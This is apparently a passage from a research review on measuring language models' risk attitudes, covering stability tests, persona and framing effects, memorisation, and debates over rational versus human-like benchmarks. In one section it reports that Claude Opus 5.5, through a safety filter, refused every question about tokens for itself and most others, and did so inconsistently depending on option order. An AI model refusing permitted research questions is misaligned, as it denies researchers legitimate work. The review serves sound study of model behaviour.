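The twelve models answered without extended reasoning, and several were already old. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They call a model stable if trivial changes to a question don't change its choices, and consistent if its attitude to risk also stays the same across different stakes, recipients and settings. Inconsistency isn't necessarily a fault, since there can be good reasons to be more careful with some things than with others.

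Their basic test is a price list. The model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. It answers 50 times for each sure amount, and a curve fitted to the answers gives the certainty equivalent.

For OpenAI's full-size models, the sure amount at which the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of taking the gamble was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but 9.49 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble over 9 tokens, takes 11 tokens over the gamble, and is indifferent at 10. If it then takes the sure 10, its choices switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. GPT-5.6 could still be mildly cautious, since a chooser who valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens would give the same answers.

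The trend was less regular among the smaller OpenAI models. One of the smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, was still at 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of neutrality. Stability mostly improved over the same generations.

Mikaelson and colleagues then tested four leading models on a larger set of changes to the question. They reworded it in 37 ways, including as legal prose and as a detective story, and added single sentences such as "My poker group will see your answer." The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens, so higher numbers mean less stability. The figures for rewording and added sentences exclude a fifth of the variants.

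| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated answers) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| An added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All amounts together or one at a time | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 |

Claude Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four models. The zeros for the other three are impressive, though the whole-token steps would not show any shift that stayed between 9 and 10 tokens.

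### Different stakes, recipients and settings

A model could give stable answers in this small game and still treat larger gambles differently. When the researchers replaced tokens with dollars and raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, the leading models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol began neutral and ended up accepting about 8% less than the expected value. The discount rose from 5% to about 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two weaker models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality at all stakes. Growing caution is compatible with a stable preference, because an extra million dollars is worth less to someone who already has several. But a fund manager who tested one of the leading models only on small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones.

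Five of nine models valued the gamble differently depending on who would receive it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, valued it at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a human. Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI system. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 9.50 for every recipient. The prompts asked the model to estimate the recipient's preferences, so the extra caution on a human's behalf may be a prediction about people rather than the model's own attitude.

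Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that the tokens would give an AI recipient extra computing power or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or give a human $10 per token. Of 42 usable comparisons with plain tokens, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards caution. Opus 5 valued the gamble 1.06 tokens lower when its own steering was at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any of these stakes.

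The last step tested the models on thirteen short, realistic scenarios about medicine, farming, AI resources and other matters. Most models stayed close to risk neutrality. The main exception was a scenario in which a pension fund chose between a guaranteed annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became strongly risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster tested only investment decisions, so their finding that every model is risk-averse may not extend to other kinds of decision.

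Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios. In one of them, it chose between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and taking an even chance of making 80 or 10. It took the 14, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. This choice scores as extreme risk aversion on the assumption that more autonomy is better. If the model does not prefer more autonomy, the choice is weak evidence about its attitude to risk.

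Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every question about tokens for itself, 69% of those about tokens for a human, and 70% of those in the AI scenarios. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so they may not reflect the model's preferences, but its responses were still severely unstable because they depended on the order of the options. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused.

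### Stable attitude or stable arithmetic?

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value and act on it. A calculation gives the same result however someone phrases the question. The older OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they saw all the amounts together or explained their reasoning first, and both conditions make calculation easier.

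The older models could usually calculate expected value correctly, however. The researchers had two other language models classify the explanations in 13,538 answers that rejected the option with the higher expected value. Most of the tested models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of their answers of this kind, and the figure was rarely wrong. The newer models gave less weight to the scenario. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written explanations are an uncertain guide to what produced a choice, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, but this shift is consistent with the models' choices.

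In the economist's sense, a model that always chooses the higher expected value has a preference, called risk neutrality. That preference holds only where the model follows the rule, and the results with dollars and pensions show that even GPT-5.6 Sol does not always follow it. Models can also give stable answers without being risk neutral. In scenarios where a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, models chose cautiously, and rewording hardly changed their choices. Their caution was less stable when the prompt left them to decide whether restraint was appropriate.

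### Prices that do not add up

A consistent ranking shows which option a model favours but not by how much. Fitting λ or a discount rate requires knowing the strength of the preference, as does bargaining over prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models' judgments of preference strength by asking them for dollar figures on behalf of users with described tastes.

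Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $340 for another, and the tickets cost $250 and $260. The first ticket is then $50 below the user's maximum, and the second is $80 below. If the researchers ask in a separate call how much the second ticket's price could rise before the user was indifferent between the two, the model should answer $30. Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each, and searched for any set of values that would reproduce the average answers.

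No model passed, and five, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed in all nine combinations of user and product. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was still 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest error on hotels but failed in only four combinations, probably because its answers varied so much from call to call that inconsistencies were harder to detect.

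The direct comparison and the two separate valuations differed detectably in 42–88% of cases, depending on the model, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2–13%. The amounts were much less reliable than the ranking, much as in Buchanan and Foster's tests. Some of the mismatch could reflect sensible behaviour that the analysis excludes, such as a user's budget limiting what they could pay. The test also asked models to estimate other people's values, and a model could be inconsistent about those while having stable preferences of its own.

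### A hundred calls and a hundred people

Studies often collect 100 answers from one model and analyse them as if they came from 100 participants. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the group may consist of 73 who would nearly always choose A and 27 who would nearly always choose B. But when a model returns A in 73 of 100 calls at temperature 1, every call had the same 73% chance of returning A, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 between the logits for A and B. Lowering the temperature would raise the count without changing the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that researchers simulating human samples can alter their results through such settings.

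The spread in a model's answers to a repeated question measures how close the choice was to a tie. With a logit gap of 5 between two answers, a model at temperature 1 gives the same answer more than 99% of the time. Unanimous answers from a group of people would suggest a shared opinion, but these answers all come from one model. Repeated calls also cannot show whether cautious choosers tend to be patient. Researchers can test this in people by comparing each person's answers to questions about risk and delay, but separate calls to one model with the same instructions have no lasting differences to compare.

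*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that treating calls to a model as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose a model chooses an option in 73% of calls, and rewording the question typically shifts that rate by 15 percentage points. An estimate of the model's general tendency from 100 calls with one wording then has a standard error of about 16 points, although the usual formula gives 4. Making 1,000 calls with that wording lowers the true error only to about 15 points, while spreading the original 100 calls over 20 wordings lowers it to about 5.

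### People are unstable too

People also sometimes choose in cycles, and the amounts they say they would pay depend on how the question is worded, so it would be unfair to deny that models have preferences because of these faults. According to research that Ford and colleagues cite, human cycles occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, and serious ones are rare once the analysis allows for random error. Similarly, in Buchanan and Foster's study, an option's position decided the models' close choices but never the obvious ones. By one measure, many leading models are steadier than people. When the choice is between a gamble and a sure amount, people move gradually to the sure amount as it rises, while most of the leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested switch within a single step.

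None of these studies gave people the same questions, so nobody knows whether people would favour the first of two identical portfolios as heavily as Qwen3 14B does. For this reason, Ford and colleagues recommend running their test on people.

Even if people's and models' answers turned out to be equally unstable, the consequences would differ. Investors have different quirks, which partly cancel out across ten thousand people. If one model managed all ten thousand accounts, a lean towards the first fund on a standard list would move them all in the same direction.

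A model's instability is also easier to manage because the model has no memory of previous calls. A developer can ask every question with the options in both orders and treat the choice as undecided when the answers conflict. For the open-weight models in Buchanan and Foster's study, this would flag about one in seven choices between risk and return, and two in five of the near-ties.

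## Whether the model is choosing, remembering an experiment or playing a role

Reordering the options and rewording the question can expose an unstable answer, but they cannot show where a stable answer comes from. The text that language models learn from includes the disease problem, Ellsberg's urns and reports of what most people chose. A model can therefore give the human answer without having the human attitude. It might have memorised the published result, or it might recognise the kind of experiment and answer as a subject is supposed to. It might also be predicting what a typical person would reply. These explanations lead to different expectations when researchers change the test:

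| Explanation | Content is new | Prompt names the experiment | Prompt assigns a different character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the attitude | Effect stays | No change | Little change |
| It recalls the published result | Effect shrinks or disappears | Effect may grow | Little change |
| It recognises the experiment | Effect stays if the design is still recognisable | Effect appears or grows | Depends on whether the character would cooperate |
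| It simulates a typical person | Effect stays | No change | Effect changes to suit the character |

These expectations are only rough. A persona prompt is an instruction, and a model with its own attitude may still follow it, as a cautious actor can play a gambler. A bias learned from text would also still be an attitude if it shaped the model's decisions in new situations. Payne suggests that language captures people's judgements about risk and that models acquired such a bias along with the language.

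### Tests for memory

The simplest way to check whether a model remembers an experiment is to ask it for the result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a version in which an AI agent received a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and had to state the size of the effect. The researchers flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. This check would miss a lot in preference experiments, because a model that knows most people chose the sure programme in the disease problem can give the human answer even if it hasn't memorised the figure of 72%.

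Rewording has a similar weakness. It stops a model from relying on word-for-word memory, but not on knowledge absorbed from many different texts. Only new material can rule out such knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and estimated the contaminated share at 13.8% from a web search and 72.5% from tests of the models' behaviour. Because the disease problem appears in so many textbooks and articles, in so many wordings, absorbed knowledge is a more likely problem than word-for-word memory.

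### Naming the experiment and changing its content

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, varies all three features in the table. Each experiment runs with and without its name in the prompt, and with either textbook content or invented content of the same structure. The prompt also assigns an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. These combinations give twelve versions of each experiment, each with 8 to 12 items and 20 repetitions. The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work as planned.

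The next table shows results from four of the other five experiments, run without a persona on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Conformity is the share of answers that follow a group's obvious mistake about the length of a line. Anchoring is how far an estimate moves with an arbitrary number, where 1 means the estimate moves as far as the number does. Framing is the difference between the gain and loss wordings in how often the model picks the sure option. Sunk cost is the rise in willingness to continue a failing project once money has gone into it.

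| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conformity depended entirely on the name. In its explanations, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so it had apparently not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models stayed near zero whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But when the prompt also told Llama 3.3 70B to be agreeable, the model conformed on 46% of the textbook items and only 4% of the invented ones, as memory would predict. (The Llama models also made more mistakes on the invented items when they answered alone, which complicates the comparison.)

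The name did not affect anchoring. The suggested number did not change the model's answer when the model had learned the correct one, but the model copied the number when the quantity was invented. Copying may be sensible, since the suggested number was the only information available. For sunk cost, the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The zeros therefore show only that the model resists sunk costs when the right decision is obvious.

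The framing result is the most relevant to attitudes to risk, but it is hard to interpret. Without the name, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, so a weaker effect could be hidden at the ceiling, as it was for Jev. With the disagreeable persona and no name, sure choices fell to around 50%, where a shift would be visible. The score was only 0.04 on the disease problem and −0.14 on the invented problem, which is opposite to the human direction. So the ceiling was probably not hiding a strong human-style effect, unless the persona itself removed it.

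Naming the experiment produced a larger effect than people show, and the effect was larger on invented content (0.79) than on the disease problem (0.62). If the model were relying on memory of the textbook percentages, we would expect a larger effect on the disease problem. However, each kind of content was tested with only one scenario, so the difference may come from the particular stories used. With the agreeable persona, the scores were almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.56. A model that knows what a framing experiment is supposed to find could produce these results without remembering any figures.

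The disagreeable persona reversed the named effect, to −0.32 on the disease problem and −0.46 on the invented one. Its only instruction was to be "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". A contrary subject who knows the expected result might well do the opposite, so the reversal would fit the idea that the model recognises the experiment. But the name may just be a hint that the wording should matter. Bose proposes separating these explanations by giving a task the wrong name. If a conformity task labelled as an anchoring study produced anchoring, the model would be following the label.

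The finding that the framing effect depends on a name may not apply to models other than gpt-oss-120B, because Bose ran every experiment except conformity on that model alone, at one temperature. All six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed framing effects on newly written scenarios. Those models may still have recognised the experimental design, which, unlike word-for-word recall, does not require having seen the text before.

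### When an experiment does not carry over

Bose also describes three ways in which a psychology experiment can stop measuring what it was designed to measure. One is persona dominance. In a test of reciprocity, a scripted colleague either did or did not do the model a favour before making a demanding request. The agreeable persona complied 100% of the time and the disagreeable one almost never, with or without the favour. Because the persona determined the answer, the test did not measure reciprocity.

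Population collapse affects experiments that compare a model's answer with other answers from the same model. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. To test whether a model does too, Bose asked it for its own preference and for the share of others who agreed, then compared its estimate with the answers from repeated calls. Because the calls agreed with one another far more than people do, the model appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) similarly reports that models' responses vary far less than people's. The remedy is to compare the model's estimate with answers from a separate population.

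The third failure is selective refusal. In an experiment on favouritism, the model divided points between groups with arbitrary labels. It refused in 10–24% of trials without a persona, depending on the version, and in 0–4% with either the agreeable or the disagreeable persona. Naming the study raised refusals for the textbook groups and lowered them for the invented ones. In the named versions, favouritism without a persona or with the agreeable one was 0.22–0.25 for textbook groups and 0.13–0.15 for invented groups, compared with about 0.35 for people. With the disagreeable persona it was only about 0.08 for both. The model's favouritism figures exclude the trials it refused. Bose almost missed the refusals because the software, which didn't recognise curly apostrophes, had recorded them as unreadable answers.

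### What a persona does to measured risk attitudes

Early work deliberately used personas to make models reproduce human errors. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to impersonate an average human who had just won or lost $5. The character could then accept or refuse a second $5 bet, with odds that favoured the earlier winner. When the winner's chance was 60%, the winner accepted in five of ten runs and the loser in all ten. At 80%, the winner always accepted and the loser never did. This pattern is weaker than the human one, because the 1992 median curves imply that a winner would refuse even at 70%.

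The same team checked whether GPT-4 was just repeating the marshmallow experiment. Playing a five-year-old, the model waited two hours for a second candy, but it took the candy at once when the later reward was two bitter melons or the wait was two years. This suggests it was doing more than copying a published result, although in another run it waited two months. Coletta and colleagues did not see memorisation as a problem because they wanted the model to imitate people. Their results show how GPT-4 portrayed a human on request, which is weak evidence of how it chose for itself.

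*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) measured how personas affect prospect theory's parameters. The researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and state its certainty equivalent for each lottery. Without a persona, its answers were close to expected value, and its loss aversion and probability weighting were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The researchers then added lists of adjectives to the start of the prompt to raise or lower one personality trait at a time.

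Openness had the clearest effect on curvature. It correlated at 0.63 with the exponent for gains and at 0.44 with the exponent for losses. People who score high on openness also tend to take more risks for gains. But no persona made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses, so neither exponent rose clearly above 1, and more open characters were only closer to risk neutrality. The same correlation could arise if less open characters calculated less carefully, without any difference in their taste for risk.

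Other results also complicate the comparison with people. More agreeable characters were less loss-averse (a correlation of −0.68), although agreeable people tend to take fewer risks. As openness increased, the exponent for gains fell in the older GPT-4 Turbo but rose in GPT-4o. If both models were accurately simulating the same kind of person, their answers should have moved in the same direction.

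A persona can also change how a model uses information. *More Than Just Style* (2026) gave small open-weight models either a "thinking" or a "feeling" persona, based on the Myers–Briggs personality types. Adding the expected payoffs to otherwise identical gambles changed 82.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's choices with the thinking persona and 50% with the feeling persona. Some of a persona's apparent effect on risk-taking may therefore depend on whether the prompt includes the expected payoffs.

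A risk persona can also change choices unrelated to risk. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that a user's stated liking for risk affected which colour of phone case a model chose for them. They tried to prevent such effects by adding that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter. In 477 test cases on five open-weight models, switching the persona still moved the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38–76% of cases, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference on that matter reduced the share of cases to 3.6% or less.

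These side effects can distort an estimate of risk attitude. When Ren and colleagues added colour labels to the brochures of two investment funds without changing the returns, the estimated effect of the risk persona shifted by 25.5 points. The models had correctly reported that the user had no colour preference, so asking them to confirm the persona would not have revealed the problem.

### Money that nobody receives

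Even if a model has an attitude of its own, a separate problem is that it has nothing at stake. It receives no money, does not wait for the later payment and has no savings to lose. Many experiments on people also use imaginary money. Kahneman and Tversky defended this by assuming that people often know how they would behave in a real choice and have no special reason to hide it.

Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested that assumption with real payments in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). When they multiplied real payoffs by 20 or more, people became much more cautious, but multiplying imaginary payoffs by the same amount made little difference. The gap seems smaller for delayed rewards. Matthew Johnson and Warren Bickel found similar discounting of real and imaginary money in a small experiment published in 2002. Imaginary payoffs are a reasonable substitute in some tasks, but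 a poor one for large gambles. Researchers can avoid this doubt by paying participants, as *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) did in a price list that compared a 75% chance of $10 with small sure amounts.

For a language model, there is no paid version of the same question to use as a check. Some of the theory also lacks an input. Expected utility usually depends on the chooser's wealth *W*. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent *c* of a 50% chance of $1,000 satisfies

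$$\ln(W + c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(W + 1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln W$$

This gives $414 for someone with $1,000 and $499 for someone with $100,000. A model has no wealth, so either answer could be right, depending on whose finances it assumes. If the prompt specifies a level of wealth, the answer describes an imagined person with that much money.

When a payment is delayed, it is unclear who would receive it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If he is right, $60 in a year would usually arrive long after the entity that chose it had stopped running.

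In a test, a promise of computing power or a change to the model is usually just another sentence in the prompt, even though it may seem more relevant to an AI system than cash. The closest thing to real payment is a reward during training, but this changes the model, so it does not reveal an existing attitude to risk the way paying a person might. If the reward is proportional to money won, training favours the choices that earn the most on average, and so teaches risk neutrality. A more practical way to introduce real stakes is to let the model's choice affect someone else's money, which tests how it acts for others.

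### If everything is simulation

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make a strong case that there is no attitude behind the answers, concluding that "it is role-play all the way down". A model learns to continue text, and a prompt makes some characters more likely than others as the source of the continuation. The model does not have to settle on one of them. In a game of twenty questions, it can answer as if it had an object in mind, but if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers.

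On this view, a fitted λ describes the character that a particular prompt produced. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a simple conversational agent has no needs or desires of its own, at least in the literal sense, so there is nothing for a payoff to satisfy. This view fits well with the reversal of gpt-oss-120B's framing effect by one sentence, and with the change in GPT-4 Turbo's risk curves when Jia and colleagues asked it to imagine a person of a certain age and education.

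The case is weaker for the assistants people use. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before fine-tuning, and they call the effect of later training unclear. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that the assistant is like a character in a story, but argue that later training selects and refines that character, whose traits then help predict what the system will do in new situations. They remain unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

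Philosophers who attribute attitudes on the basis of overall behaviour would say that a character that reliably avoids losses in many situations is loss-averse, whatever produces the behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that attributing beliefs and desires to models is attractive partly because it offers a natural way to explain what they do. Chalmers prefers the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leave open whether the system has a mind.

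The practical reply holds whichever of these views is correct. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a role. If an AI agent sells an investor's portfolio in a panic, the investor loses the same amount whether the panic was real or simulated. But a simulated attitude matters in this way only if it governs what the agent does as well as how it describes itself.

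Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested that condition on four small open-weight models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered the models' internal activity and measured the effect on two questionnaires about personality or risk and on two games in which a player turns over cards or inflates a balloon for a growing reward, at the risk of losing it. Steering directions based on descriptions of personality changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but behaviour in none of 40. Directions based on a model's own choices in one game changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but they hardly affected the questionnaires and kept only about 7% of their effect in the other game.

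Zhu and colleagues' results seem to give more support to a general disposition, because the direction they derived from Gemma's gambles also changed its ratings of everyday risks. But those ratings measured how risky Gemma considered an act, not whether it would do it. Kocielnik and colleagues combined two directions to make a model describe itself as cautious while playing more boldly, or the reverse. So a persona that changes a model's answers to a risk questionnaire may not change its decisions.

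## Whether a model should be scored against people or against rational choice

Suppose that a model takes a sure $45 over an even chance of $100, and keeps doing so when trivial details of the question change. Researchers have at least four standards for judging that choice, and the standards disagree:

| Standard | Verdict on taking the $45 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose as the average person does | Right | With the 1992 median curves, the gamble is worth about $37 |
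| Maximise expected value | Wrong | The gamble pays $50 on average |
| Be consistent with some expected utility function | Allowed | With square-root utility, the gamble is worth $25 |
| Follow the user's own attitude | Depends on the user | Right for someone who would swap the gamble for $40, wrong for someone who would want at least $48 |

Expected utility theory is demanding only when it is applied to several choices together. Someone with logarithmic utility of total wealth would take a sure $45 over a coin flip for $100 only if they owned less than about $203. A consistent chooser who would take the $45 at every level of wealth must also refuse any coin flip that risks losing $175, however large the possible gain. Few people would defend that refusal if the possible gain were $1 million.

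Calling the $45 a bias therefore requires an assumption beyond the axioms. Risk aversion doesn't violate them, and neither does impatience, since no discount rate is correct in itself. A researcher who counts every cautious or impatient answer as an error is using expected value or a market interest rate as the standard, and should defend that choice.

### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

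Bini and colleagues scored models against both people and rational choice, using three labels. They labeled an answer "rational" if someone with an expected utility function and correct beliefs would give it, "human-like" if it was irrational but most people give it, and "other" otherwise. For each of four model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama), they tested a large model from 2023 or 2024, a smaller model and a predecessor. The table gives the most common label for each large model on the six preference questions, with that label's share of 100 answers.

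| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus of $1,000 followed by gains, or $2,000 followed by losses | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Rational, 100% |
| An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | Rational, 100% | Human-like, 66% | Human-like, 88% | Rational, 100% |
| A 0.1% chance of winning or losing $5,000, or a sure $5 | Rational, 92% | Other, 100% | Other, 100% | Other, 72% |
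| A five-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 or a $125 calculator | Human-like, 81% | Other, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% |
| A known or an unknown urn, betting on red and then on black | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% |
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then the same choice 30 days later | Rational, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 93% |

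(The paper numbers the last two questions in one order in its summary and in the opposite order in its prompts, so those two rows could be the wrong way round.)

On these questions, the large models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to give the rational answer and 27 points more likely to give the human one. They were also 33 points less likely than the smaller models to give the rational answer. On ten questions about beliefs, however, the large models were 41 points more likely than their predecessors to answer rationally, and 24 points more likely than the smaller models. One of these questions asks whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys.

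Two tasks with charts gave similar results for the six models that could read images. When forecasting one step ahead in a random series, the smaller models expected high and low values to persist for too long, as people do, while the larger ones were mostly accurate. When deciding how much to invest in a stock, the larger models responded more to visually striking parts of its price chart, as people also tend to do.

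The "rational" labels are open to question. In the bonus question, the "rational" answer is to take the sure option both times, which requires some risk aversion. In the $110 coin flip, it is to accept, which allows only a little. Someone with $20,000 and logarithmic utility would give both answers, so the standard here is mild risk aversion rather than risk neutrality. The four scores of 100% on the urn question are also weaker evidence than they appear, because both urns paid the same and a tie-breaking habit could produce them, as in Tak and colleagues' test. The delay question is a better test, because no constant discount rate would lead someone to choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow but wait the extra day when both payments are a month away.

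Bini and colleagues conjecture that the preference results arise because advanced models rely more on training from human feedback, which makes their answers resemble what people prefer. They did not test this, and all twelve models had some such training, so its presence alone cannot account for the differences between them. Memorization could explain both trends. Textbooks give the correct answer to the hospital question, but for Ellsberg's urns they report what most people choose. A larger model that had memorized more of these texts would look more rational about beliefs and more human about preferences. The chart tasks suggest that memorization is not the whole explanation, because they used data that no textbook discusses.

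The team also tried to correct the biases by adding a sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points on preferences and three on beliefs. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility did not reliably raise the share further. Adding a summary of prospect theory and telling the model to avoid the mistakes it describes lowered the share by 29 points compared with the single sentence.

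Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Another possible cause is that the summary revealed the expected answers, much as naming the experiment produced a framing effect in Bose's study. The recipe may have failed because the answer template put the choice before the explanation.

### Why later models look less human

Later studies found a shift towards risk neutrality, Ge and colleagues in reasoning models and Mikaelson and colleagues across successive generations of OpenAI's full-size models. These results can be consistent with the earlier ones, because making a conversational model larger is a different change from training one to reason before answering. The 2023–24 models had to choose before explaining, and most of them predate the heavy training in mathematical reasoning that seems to separate the two groups.

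The questions differ too. The options tie in the bonus, long-shot and urn questions (if one thinks the urn's colours equally likely), as they do in Payne's scenarios, whereas each of Ge and colleagues' pairs had a better option. A current model could therefore be risk-neutral on one test and human-like on the other. It could also score worse as it became more consistent, because a risk-neutral model that broke ties in favour of the gamble would get the label "other" on the bonus question.

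Running the sixteen original questions on current models, first unchanged and then with one option improved by a few dollars, would show how much of the disagreement comes from ties. If the human pattern disappeared when one option was better, the newer models would retain that pattern only as a way of breaking ties.

### Are the human answers mistakes?

Matching people's answers is a less attractive goal if those answers are partly errors. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether they are, using sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 are empty. The lottery version pays the contents of one box opened at random. The other version, which he calls a deterministic mirror, pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at anything else is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

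People overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and did the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one task tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation of 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from shortcuts people use because valuing anything with several parts takes effort.

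His critics attribute his results to confusion about the task. In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) point out that 75% of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a clearly worse prospect above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also explains that careless answers can mimic the pattern, because random choices on a scale from $0 to $25 average near the middle, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance.

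Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no errors, the mean value of the mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the two tasks remained correlated. A larger study gives the critics more support. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people on risk aversion over small stakes and the related tendency to switch towards the riskier option when all the probabilities fall in proportion. Both patterns were robust for real lotteries, but in the riskless versions they shrank sharply once people understood that no risk was involved.

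Complexity probably contributes to human risk-taking, but the evidence that it produces most of the pattern is weak. Even if it did, prospect theory could still describe people's choices accurately. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* stresses that he does not reject the theory, which was always meant to be descriptive. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that complexity helps explain probability weighting and loss aversion but doesn't replace them. He notes that Kahneman and Tversky expected these departures from expected utility to have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

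Mirrors would be a useful control for language models. A model that undervalues a 90% chance of $25 but values the mirror at exactly $22.50 is responding to the risk. If it undervalues both, it has probably misread the question, miscalculated or copied the human pattern. The shortcut saves people effort, but a model gains little by reproducing it if it can multiply 0.9 by 25 with very little computation.

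### Training a model to share a person's attitude

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to make models follow a particular person's attitude to risk. They gave 400 invented personas to two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. When asked to classify each persona as an investor, Llama called 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse. When splitting $10 between a stock fund and Treasury notes, it put an average of $6.33 into stocks for men and $5.11 for women. These differences did not carry over to a series of lottery choices, from which the researchers estimated almost identical prospect theory curves for the two sexes, with a λ of 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women.

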